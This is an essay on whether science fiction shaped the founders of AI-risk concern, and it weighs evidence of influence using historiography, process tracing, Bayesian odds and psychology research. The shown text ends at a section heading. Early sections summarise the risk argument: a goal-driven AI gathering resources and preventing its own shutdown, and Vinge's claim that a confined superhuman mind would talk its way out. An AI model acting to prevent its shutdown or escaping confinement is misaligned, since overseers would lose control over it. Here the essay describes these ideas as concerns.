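# What founders' reading and citations show about fiction's role in concern about AI risk

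## What is the dispute about fiction and AI risk?

AI risk concern is the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. A fairly small number of writers, donors and researchers turned that belief into a field of study between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. Stories about artificial beings that destroy their makers are much older. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human being but one. Muehlhauser (2012) included the play in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

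The dispute is about whether concern about AI risk came from fiction. Some critics, including Heffernan (2024) in *Orga is not Mecha*, hold that the fear has its roots there. Defenders of the concern answer that they reached it by argument and later used stories to explain it. The suspicion that fiction is behind the fear is at least sixty years old. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (October 1964), Burck compared the new unease about computers with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

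### The concern and its founders

The argument, as its best-known defenders make it, does not require the machine to be malicious. Suppose an AI system has a goal, even a harmless one such as winning a game, and is very good at finding ways to achieve it. Getting more resources, improving its technology and making sure nobody switches it off would all help it win. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Khatchadourian's magazine profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described the result as a machine that gives human life as much consideration as people give ants. People would be competing with a more intelligent system for resources they also need.

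The usual explanation of how machines might get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid run of improvement that leaves human intelligence behind. The statistician I. J. Good gave it that name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). (Later writers date the idea to 1964, 1965 or 1966. He had finished the text in May 1964, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.) He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep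 it under control.

The danger lies entirely in the proviso, which Good did not dwell on. He opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. So a person can believe in the intelligence explosion and look forward to it, as several people in this history did for a time. Concern about AI risk combines the expectation that machines will surpass people with the judgement that this could go very badly. A story could have given someone either of these without the other.

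The Singularity is a related idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. He adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and quoted him at length, but said Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was also a prize-winning science-fiction novelist, which complicates the discussion later in this report.

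The founders are the people whose writing, money or organisations made AI risk a field of study. Four of them matter most here.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says that its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and that Yudkowsky came to see the danger only between 2000 and 2003. His later blog posts led to the community site LessWrong, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

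Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, published his first paper on superintelligence in 1998 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and brought concern about AI risk to the general public.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, contributed money and organisation. CERN's *Tallinn, Jaan* recounts that he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astrophysicist Martin Rees. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and both organisations were operating by 2015.

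Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the only one of the four founders who made his career in AI research. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by more than 1,500 universities, according to Foresight Institute's *Stuart Russell*. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI with a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project.

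### Three rival claims

People who argue about fiction and AI risk tend to run together three different claims.

- Fiction supplied the idea. The founders first met the thought of machines beyond human control in novels and films, and their arguments came afterwards, in support of a fear that they already had.
- Fiction prepared people to take the idea seriously. The idea itself came from arguments such as Good's, but readers of science fiction gave those arguments a hearing where other people would have laughed.
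- Fiction only illustrated the idea. The founders held it for other reasons and cited stories because their audiences knew them. This is illustration after the fact.

Heffernan's position is closest to the first. The Singularity Institute placed itself near the third when it declared an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". In a passage that Khatchadourian quotes, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction, and that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously. All sides can use this remark. It shows that the idea was already in science fiction when Good wrote and that he knew this, but not whether he got the idea there or worked it out himself and then noticed that science fiction had it too.

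One claim could be true of Yudkowsky and another of Russell. Which claim is true of a given person depends on what influence fiction had on them. In ordinary use, "influence" can mean anything from changing someone's beliefs to leaving a fond memory. Here, a work influenced a person if, without it, that person would have held the idea later, differently or not at all.

This is a counterfactual test, so having read or even loved a book is not enough to pass it. A novel does pass if it only brought someone's worry forward by five years. The test applies to individuals rather than the world at large, so a novel might have been decisive for one founder even if somebody else would have raised the same alarm a few years later without it.

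Fiction's influence also does not settle whether the concern is correct. Heffernan calls the fear an "irrational anxiety, given that fiction is not science", which judges the belief by its origin. But people pick up true beliefs from novels as well as false ones from journals. Where the concern came from is a historical question, and the answer does not depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous.

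### Five things a story can do

"Fiction influenced him" can mean at least five things.

A story can introduce readers to the idea of a self-improving machine without making the machine frightening. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", published in 1956, some years before Good's paper, a computer keeps adjusting and correcting itself until it has outgrown humanity, and it ends by creating a new universe.

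A story can give someone a motive or a career. For example, Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...* argues that rich technologists are trying to build what they read about when they were young. If that is right, it explains why they want to build these things, but not why anyone fears them, and the people who fear them are often not the ones who want to build them.

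Stories also supply words and examples. When Vinge discussed building rules of conduct into a superhuman mind, he wrote "Asimov's Laws" in brackets and didn't need to explain further, because his readers knew the robots of Asimov's stories and the rules they obey. Wilks, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), traced the idea of superintelligence to Good and to a warning by Alan Turing in 1951, then immediately discussed HAL 9000, the ship's computer that commits murder in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When a lecturer mentions HAL, the audience learns very little about how he formed his opinions.

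Science fiction could also contribute by bringing people together. It has magazines, clubs and conventions, and the people who meet through them talk about more than the stories. Vinge, for example, wrote an essay for the British national science-fiction convention in 1996. Someone could first hear a serious argument about AI from a person in such a setting, rather than from a novel, but might never have gone there without reading the novels.

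Last, writers sometimes cite a story to argue against it. The Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. It thought the more likely danger was machines that were indifferent and needed resources. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom finds it hard to believe in films where somebody stops the computer at the last minute. Arguing against a story can still influence an author's thinking, since someone who keeps answering *The Terminator* may stress points that he would otherwise have left out. But citing the film this way is poor evidence that he got his fear from it.

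An invented case shows how easily one of these can be mistaken for another. At thirteen, Anna reads a novel about a lighthouse computer that locks out its keepers. She writes in her diary that she will learn programming because of it, and she does. At twenty-five she has never worried about AI. Then a colleague hands her a paper arguing that a machine with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off. She tries for a month to find the mistake, fails, and starts to worry. At thirty she gives public talks on the danger and opens each one by describing the novel.

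Anna's diary is evidence about her career, and her talks are evidence about her choice of examples. The colleague's paper is the important evidence for where she got the idea. A critic who has seen only the diary and the talks will conclude that it came from the novel, because the same computer appears in both. The novel did influence her concern in the sense that, without it, she might not have become a programmer, met the colleague or seen the paper. But its plot had nothing to do with that influence. A novel about a friendly lighthouse computer would have had the same effect, and a chemistry set might have too. Critics who say that the fear came from fiction seldom mean this kind of influence.

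### Where fiction stops

Much of the later evidence depends on the distinction, which is easy to miss, between fiction and futurist nonfiction by people who also write novels. Vinge is the main example. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* lists stories by him from 1965 onwards, including *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), set on an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which a malign AI wakes after five billion years and destroys millions of civilisations. He also wrote nonfiction on the subject during this period. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his work, gives an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine for January 1983 as his first "fling at the Singularity" in print, three years before *Marooned in Realtime*. His 1993 essay was a talk for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre.

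In its account of Yudkowsky's institute, the magazine Arc credits "the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge" with popularising the name "Singularity". This is accurate, but a hurried reader will think the idea came from a novel. In his 1993 essay, Vinge discussed trends in computer hardware and Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, and argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up for long. He compared it to being confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, where sooner or later you would talk your way out. These are claims about the real future, made in his own voice, which a reader can check or dispute. The sensible rule is to classify a text by what it contains rather than by its author's other occupation, which makes the essay nonfiction and *A Fire Upon the Deep* fiction. By the same rule, the fable about sparrows and an owl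 that opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is fiction inside a work of argument.

The rule still allows for fiction to have had some influence. Vinge cited a Greg Bear story to illustrate great changes happening within hours, and he thought science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the coming Singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future" that spoiled their plots. If his own idea grew out of that trouble with plots, then fiction influenced his essay and reached its readers at second hand. This report calls it indirect influence when fiction reaches a person through someone else's essay, conversation or community, without the person reading the fiction. That is a different claim from saying that the reader learned the fear from novels, and it needs different evidence.

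### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on this dispute. One is the contemporaneous record, meaning a letter, post, notebook or draft written at the time of the events it is used to establish. A good example is from September 1998, when the Extropians spent two weeks arguing about Vinge's Singularity. The Extropians were a technology-optimist movement whose email list brought together several people who later wrote about AI risk. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) show what Yudkowsky was writing two years before he co-founded his institute, and Vinge himself took part in the discussion.

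Self-reports are people's later accounts of what influenced them, given in memoirs, interviews and surveys. One example is Bostrom's remarks to Khatchadourian about his distaste for science fiction. Self-reports are plentiful and often the only evidence available, but people give them years after the event, knowing what their critics say about them.

Citations are the easiest evidence to count. A reader can tally the novels and the computer science works in Vinge's reference list, for example. But authors cite works for many reasons, including that readers will recognise them, so citation counts are most useful for studying an author's words and examples and least useful for tracing where an idea began.

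Surveys of researchers give less detail about each person than a biography does, but they cover many more people. Unlike founders' biographies, they can include people who read the same novels as the founders and never came to worry about AI.

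## What would show that a book influenced a thinker?

We can't observe whether Yudkowsky would have come to fear AI without reading science fiction as a child, so anyone who asks whether a book influenced him has to rely on indirect evidence: what he could have read and when, what he wrote soon afterwards, and where else he could have found the same idea. Historians of ideas have argued since at least the 1960s about how much such evidence can prove. Political scientists have developed separate tests for finding the cause of a single event, and these are easy to apply to a book's influence on a reader.

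### Skinner's conditions

The strictest standard comes from a historian of political thought, Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. Historians, he complained, read an argument in one work, remember a similar argument in an earlier one, and start talking about influence. He would allow the word only where three conditions hold:

- The ideas of the two writers are genuinely similar.
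- The later writer could not have found the idea in anyone except the earlier writer.
- The similarity is very unlikely to be chance, which includes the later writer working the idea out alone.

Two texts can have much less in common than they seem to. Marsilius of Padua, writing in the fourteenth century, distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people, and modern commentators have debated whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the debate meaningless, because the historical thinking behind that doctrine began some two centuries after Marsilius died, and because Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom. Similarly, *R.U.R.* and the founders' argument both end with humanity dead, but only the play's ending depends on a rebellion, so the shared ending doesn't by itself show that they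 share an idea.

The requirement that there be no other source is harder to meet. Skinner held that two standard claims in his own field fail: that Hobbes influenced Locke and that Bolingbroke influenced Burke. Someone growing up in the 1980s or 1990s could have found the idea that machines might outgrow human control in Good's paper, Vinge's essay, several famous films or many novels. To credit one of those novels, a historian would have to rule out every other source.

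A story can resemble a later invention by chance. A reader gives a good example in a comment on an essay about the power of fiction by Harms, a novelist who writes about AI. In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Sherlock Holmes invents a chemical test that identifies dried bloodstains, and a real test followed in 1900. The story came first and the resemblance is close, but chemistry was advancing quickly, as the reader concedes, and a chemist could have developed the test without reading detective stories.

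The psychologist B. F. Skinner had laid down much the same rule in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He wrote that to prove literary borrowing, one must find a similar passage in a work the author could have read and also show that the author was not likely to write it for other reasons (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2025). The two rules are similar, but a claim that B. F. Skinner influenced Quentin Skinner, who wrote twelve years later, fails Quentin Skinner's own conditions. Every lawyer in a plagiarism case needs some version of these rules, so Quentin Skinner had plenty of other places to find his, and he could easily have thought of it himself.

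### Does anything pass?

Critics usually object that almost nothing satisfies these conditions. Skinner himself admitted that it would be very hard to show that a writer could not have developed an idea independently. Hyrkkänen examined the conditions for using the concept of influence properly in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences, and concluded that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible.

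Some historians take this as a reason to give up the word "influence". According to Browning's *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought* (2010), Skinner objected that the word names a connection between two thinkers without explaining it. Conal Condren objected that it implies the later thinker is a passive recipient, when people choose what to read, take what they want from it and argue with the rest. Carvalho, in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, adds that the word is convenient but often ambiguous. By Browning's account, though, the philosophers R. G. Collingwood and Mark Bevir support the idea of influence. Skinner also softened later. He had campaigned early on against reading classic texts as timeless wisdom, and in an interview published in 2002 he called that campaign a "terrorist attack" that was both abusive and ill-judged as philosophy.

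Condren's complaint is fair, but it does not undermine this report's counterfactual definition of influence. Suppose a reader argues with a novel for a month and comes to believe something new. The reader was active throughout, but without the novel would not have formed that belief, or not at that time.

Requiring that an idea have no other possible source has a more serious fault, because it confuses what a person could have read with what the person did read. Suppose a boy gets an idea from a novel. Another novel he hasn't read may contain the same idea, but that doesn't change where he got it. If historians applied the condition literally, they couldn't trace anyone's idea to a particular book once two people had published it, which would rule out most popular ideas.

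Other sources still make any single attribution less probable, and they limit how much difference the book can have made. If a boy would have met the idea in another novel a month later, the first novel only gave it to him a month sooner. The effect of other sources also depends on how broad the claim is. Ten science fiction novels with the same plot weaken the claim that a particular one of them made Yudkowsky afraid, but not the claim that science fiction did, since the other nine are science fiction too. The rival explanations for that broader claim are nonfiction and independent thought.

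So it seems better to use Skinner's conditions as questions about the evidence than as tests that a claim must pass. But they do not specify how much a given letter or interview should change anyone's mind, and most arguments about the founders are over evidence of that kind.

### Four tests for a single case

In political science, process tracing is the close examination of evidence about how one event came about. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, builds on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett to sort this evidence into four tests. The tests cover the four combinations of whether the evidence is necessary, meaning the claim must be rejected without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that finding it is enough to accept the claim.

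| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Rival explanations, if it turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (neither necessary nor sufficient) | Claim is relevant but unconfirmed | Claim slightly weaker | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop (necessary) | Claim is relevant but unconfirmed | Claim eliminated | Somewhat weaker |
| Smoking gun (sufficient) | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat weaker | Substantially weaker |
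| Doubly decisive (both) | Claim confirmed | Claim eliminated | Eliminated |

An invented case illustrates the differences. In March 1995, Ruth, a virologist, sends her institute a memo warning that a virus could escape from its freezers. A colleague says she got the idea from *Cold Store*, a 1991 thriller. Ruth's friends say she got it from a 1993 safety report.

The colleague points out that Ruth reads two thrillers a month. This is straw-in-the-wind evidence. It makes it a little more likely that she read *Cold Store*, but plenty of people read that many thrillers and never think about freezers.

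The colleague can be right only if Ruth had access to the thriller before she first had the worry. A diary entry from 1989 describing the same danger would disprove the claim. Without such an entry, the claim remains possible but gains little support, since every other book on sale in 1991 passes the same test.

Then somebody finds a letter from Ruth to her sister, postmarked August 1992. Ruth writes that she finished *Cold Store* on the train and went straight down to look at the freezers, which had never worried her before. The letter is a smoking gun. If nobody had found it, the colleague's claim would have been only slightly weaker, because most people who are shaken by a thriller do not write a letter about it.

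A doubly decisive test needs evidence that separates the two explanations completely. Suppose the thriller's author invented the claim that the virus survives for 41 days in meltwater, while the safety report gives nine days. Suppose too that Ruth must have copied her figure from one of the two. She used the thriller if her memo gives 41 days, and the report if it gives nine. This is why shared mistakes are excellent evidence of copying. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available.

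Even the 41 days could prove that the thriller supplied the figure in Ruth's memo without proving that it made her worry, since she might already have been worried when she bought it. Collier therefore stresses that a researcher has to specify the claim carefully before choosing or weighing evidence. He also warns against treating the four categories rigidly, since the same document may count as a straw for one researcher and a smoking gun for another who knows more about the background. If the postmark on Ruth's letter were illegible, the letter would no longer be a smoking gun and would be much weaker evidence.

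Another limit of the table is that it works best when the explanations exclude one another, as Collier acknowledged in a note added in 2019. Sherry Zaks had shown in 2017 that rival explanations often don't. Ruth may have read the thriller, started to worry, and then written the memo only when the report convinced her that the worry was realistic. Similarly, strong evidence that Good's paper persuaded someone about AI does not rule out fiction's influence, because fiction may have made that person willing to read Good.

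Harms's essay describes two possible cases of film influencing Ronald Reagan, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. In the summer of 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a world war, and then ordered a national security review of hacking. The film and the order are close in time and share a specific subject. In the second case, Reagan's administration wanted lasers that could shoot down missiles, and in 1940 he had starred in *Murder in the Air*, a spy film whose plot depends on a similar device. Four decades separate the film from the policy, and only the resemblance connects them. Harms treats this as weak evidence, writing "perhaps" and later allowing that the connection may be a coincidence.

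### Putting numbers on the evidence

"Slightly weaker" and "substantially weaker" are vague, so people can interpret them however suits them. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, observes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the branch of probability that deals with how evidence should change a belief. Applying this logic formally requires only multiplication.

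The central quantity is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The figures in this example are invented. A historian is judging whether a novel gave a thinker her central idea. Before looking at any evidence about this particular thinker, the historian puts the odds that it did at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

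The first piece of evidence is the thinker's recollection, in an interview thirty years later, that the novel gave her the idea. Suppose that 60% of people in her position would say this if it were true, and that 30% would say it if it were false, because people misremember and because it makes a good story. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

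Next the historian finds a letter, written in the week she read the novel, describing the idea as new to her and naming the book. Suppose that 10% of people influenced by a novel would leave such a letter, compared with 0.5% of people who weren't. The letter is then 20 times as likely if the novel influenced her, so odds of 1 to 2 become 20 to 2, or 10 to 1, and the probability rises to 91%.

The same figures show why finding a smoking gun can change the probability a lot while failing to find one changes it little. If the historian searches thoroughly and finds no letter, the relevant ratio is 90% over 99.5%, or about 0.9, and the probability falls from 33% to 31%. Failing a hoop test, by contrast, rules the claim out. If the thinker wrote the idea down before the novel existed, the ratio is zero, so the probability falls to zero and stays there whatever anyone later recalls.

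Critics and defenders of AI risk concern will not agree on the starting odds. Suppose a critic begins at even odds and a defender at 1 to 19, or 5%. After the recollection alone, the critic is at 67% and the defender at about 10%, and both can feel that the interview supports their view. The letter raises these to 98% and 68%, so both now think the novel was probably an influence. Much of the quarrel about founders and fiction is between people who have different starting odds and are exchanging evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

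The two ratios can be multiplied only if, once we know whether the claim is true, having the recollection makes the letter no more likely, and vice versa. Suppose a biographer found the letter, showed it to the thinker, and then asked her about the novel. She would probably have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so her recollection would have a ratio close to 1 and add almost nothing. The correct calculation multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by the letter's ratio of 20, which gives 5 to 1, or 83%, instead of 91%.

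That mistake is small, but it grows quickly when a person tells the same anecdote many times. Five interviews, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would give a combined ratio of 32 if they were independent, and would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 89%. But if the later four merely repeat the first, they count as one recollection, and the probability should still be 33%. People who become well known for their views on AI give many interviews, so anyone who counts up their remarks about science fiction is likely to make this mistake.

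Nobody can measure these ratios for a real founder, and a precise-looking probability for Bostrom or Tallinn would be worthless. The arithmetic is still useful for comparison. Using it means estimating how often a person who was not influenced would give the same interview or include the same citation, and that estimate is often fairly high.

### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

The physicist Leo Szilard is a favourite example of a scientist influenced by a novel, and his case is better documented than most. According to Harms, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) contains the first use of the term "atomic bomb". In Harms's account, Szilard remembered the book in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, declared that harvesting nuclear power was hopeless. Szilard set out to prove him wrong, and the first artificial chain reaction followed nine years later.

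Szilard was more guarded in his own recollections decades later. He said he read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and it made "a very great impression" on him. But he regarded it as fiction, it didn't start him wondering whether such things could happen, and he had not yet worked in nuclear physics. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he was irritated by a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. Soon afterwards he realized that if an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction.

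Leo Szilard began applying for patents in March 1934. That month he also sent some pages of H. G. Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, the founder of Britain's General Electric Company, and told him that the writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than the scientists. In 1936 he assigned a patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later explained that he had known what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

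"Wells influenced Szilard" could mean that Szilard got the physics from Wells's novel, that the novel convinced him atomic energy was feasible, or that he learned from it what atomic energy would do to the world. The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

Szilard's idea of a chain of multiplying neutrons fails Skinner's first test, genuine similarity, because it is not in Wells's book. Wells's bombs run on an invented element that keeps exploding for days, and he wrote eighteen years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron. Wells dates his fictional breakthrough to 1933, the year Szilard had his idea, but that is a coincidence.

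There is at best weak evidence that the book set Szilard thinking about whether such things could happen, and he said that it had not. Rutherford's speech is more likely to have done so.

The claim about consequences is the strong one. The similarity is real, since the novel describes both industrial atomic power and cities destroyed by atomic bombs. But the claim fails Skinner's condition that there be no other possible source. Wells took his science from *The Interpretation of Radium* by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which he dedicated the novel, and a physicist in Berlin could have read Soddy directly. Szilard himself named Wells's novel within two years of reading it, so if the condition excludes this case, that counts against the condition.

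Szilard's memory that the novel made a great impression on him is only weak evidence, a straw in the wind, because many readers of Wells could report the same. The claim of influence must also pass a hoop test: he must have read the novel before he acted on it. His letter to Hirst shows that he knew the book in 1934, so the claim passes for the secrecy of 1936. But the letter came six months after his idea of September 1933, and the only evidence that he read the book in 1932 is his own memory.

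The letter is also the closest thing to conclusive evidence, but it is ambiguous. Szilard was writing to a rich industrialist who could help him, and a few pages by a famous novelist were a good way to get his interest. He might have sent them even if Wells had contributed nothing to his thinking. In that case he was using Wells to illustrate an idea he already had, though six months after having it rather than thirty years. His letter therefore deserves a much lower ratio than the invented letter's 20. His remark that he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean is far more explicit, but it is a late recollection.

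No evidence in the case is doubly decisive. A note by Szilard from the autumn of 1933 would come close if it mentioned the danger of bombs and named Wells as the reason he saw it. Even then, Szilard had another motive for secrecy that no document could rule out. He had just fled Nazi Germany and could foresee without reading Wells what its government would do with a new weapon.

Wells most likely gave Szilard none of the physics and little or none of his confidence that it would work, but did give him a vivid picture of the stakes before almost any other physicist had one. If Szilard would otherwise have sought secrecy later, or not at all, then the novel influenced him. That influence may have been important, but it is much smaller than in the popular story that a novel led to the bomb.

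### A checklist for the founders

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and Russell can each be put through the same questions.

1. What exactly is the story supposed to have caused? An interest in AI, a belief in superhuman machines, the fear of them and a fondness for quoting HAL are separate effects.
2. When did the person first express the concern, in a text with a date on it, and had they read the story by then? It is the concern that needs a date, not the career. Skinner noted that commentators call Locke a liberal although at thirty he held authoritarian views that he later abandoned. Yudkowsky likewise came to fear AI only after he had co-founded his institute, so a novel from his childhood has to account for the years in which he was not afraid.
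3. Does the story contain the particular idea, or only the same ending? A shared mistake or an odd detail counts for more than a shared theme.
4. What else had the person read or heard by that date that contained the idea?
5. Who recorded the connection, how long afterwards, and for what audience?
6. How often would someone whom the story had *not* influenced have left the same evidence?
7. If there is no trace of influence, would one have survived? Years of archived posts to an email list make silence mean something. A childhood that left no documents does not.
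8. Are several pieces of evidence really one piece, repeated?

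## How reliable are people's accounts of what influenced them?

Most of what we know about the founders' reading comes from self-reports, and some of the founders may not be entirely truthful. But honest people can also be wrong about what influenced them, sometimes within a minute of the event, and they can mistake another person's idea for their own. Psychologists have studied both errors in the laboratory, and in a few historical cases a dated document survives that can be compared with the person's memory.

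### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), compared what changed people's behaviour in many experiments with what they believed had changed it. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by in a store judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

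In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole extract. Others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found it. The researchers then showed everyone the two descriptions and asked how each had affected them, or would have if they had read it. Of the students who had read about the crib, 86% said the description had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read the descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects the others reported.

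Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own reactions mostly work out what would plausibly produce such a reaction, rather than remembering what happened in their heads. They are right when the plausible cause is the real one. In another experiment, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers were accurate about which details had affected their view of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between the reported and true effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who never saw the file and guessed what effect such details would have, did about as well on intelligence and about as badly on liking.

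The theory that science fiction makes people afraid of machines is familiar. A founder who tells an interviewer that novels must have contributed to his worries may be remembering their influence, or he may be applying the theory to himself. A critic who treats the remark as a confession could be mistaking a shared assumption for evidence of that influence.

Nisbett and Wilson questioned people within seconds or minutes of the events they asked about. They expected later accounts to be more stereotyped, because people forget the real influence and substitute a plausible one. People also forget what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools, then had a well-prepared fellow student argue against them in a discussion. Most of the students who had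 supported busing came to oppose it. These original supporters remembered their earlier position as, on average, opposed to busing, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check. None of the students thought the discussion had changed his position. Someone who once welcomed superhuman AI and now fears it could similarly misremember when the fear began.

### The case against the paper

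Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. They also admitted that the stocking buyers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the review was selective and that the data could reflect what subjects thought the experimenters wanted to hear. The second objection is fair for the Updike study, since asking a student how a passage affected her suggests that it did. Other critics reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

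The stocking study has drawn particular criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position really caused the choices. Shoppers may have examined the pairs one after another from left to right, in which case the order of comparison would explain the result. Nisbett and Wilson had made a similar suggestion, that shoppers might have a habit of holding out for later items. If the order of comparison determined the choices, the people who failed to mention position were not overlooking the true cause.

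*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation (the sincere giving of false explanations), raises the possibility that some shoppers heard "why did you choose these?" as a request to justify their choice rather than to name its cause. A philosopher who is asked why he worries about AI is likely to hear the question the same way and give the arguments he thinks should persuade the listener. His answer can be honest and still leave out where he first met the idea.

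The best evidence that people know what influenced their decisions comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine features listed for each option. They then estimated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the true weights from the choices. The correlation between estimated and true weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and were paid for guessing that person's weights correctly. Their guesses were less accurate than the person's own estimates, which suggests that people know something about their own decisions that an outsider can't infer.

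But these people were reporting on features they had just looked at, not explaining where their liking for large kitchens came from. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that researchers have wrongly treated the psychological causes of a decision as what people introspect on, when they should have looked at the process of deciding. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it gives little support to what memoirs say about influence. A founder can probably say which considerations moved him when he weighed Good's argument. But whether the novels he read as a child made him willing to weigh it is a question about much earlier causes, which he has to answer by inference, like everyone else.

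### Taking a remembered idea for one's own

Cryptomnesia is mistaking a remembered idea for a new one. If it is common, a founder could get an idea from a novel, forget the novel, and later sincerely report that he had worked the idea out himself.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard experiment on unconscious plagiarism in 1989. People sat in groups and took turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall only their own items, and finally to produce new ones that nobody had given. In both tasks, some people gave other people's answers as their own. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the rate at 3 to 9% of cases.

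Later experiments found conditions that raise the rate of unconscious plagiarism. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer at finding words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's subjects had, and the rate depended on the delay and on how thoroughly they had taken in the words. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, improving ideas from an earlier session doubled the rate at which people claimed someone else's ideas when they tried to recall their own a week later. It made no difference whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for someone else's.

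These rates can't be applied to a novel read at twelve and an argument published at thirty. But developing an idea doubled the error within a week, and some people develop an idea for years, so "I thought of it myself" is weaker evidence than it sounds. People also make the opposite mistake. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), people trying to recall a partner's ideas often included their own, and did this more often than they claimed the partner's ideas for themselves. By analogy, a person could credit a favourite novel with a thought of his own that he had while reading it.

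### Darwin's memory of Malthus

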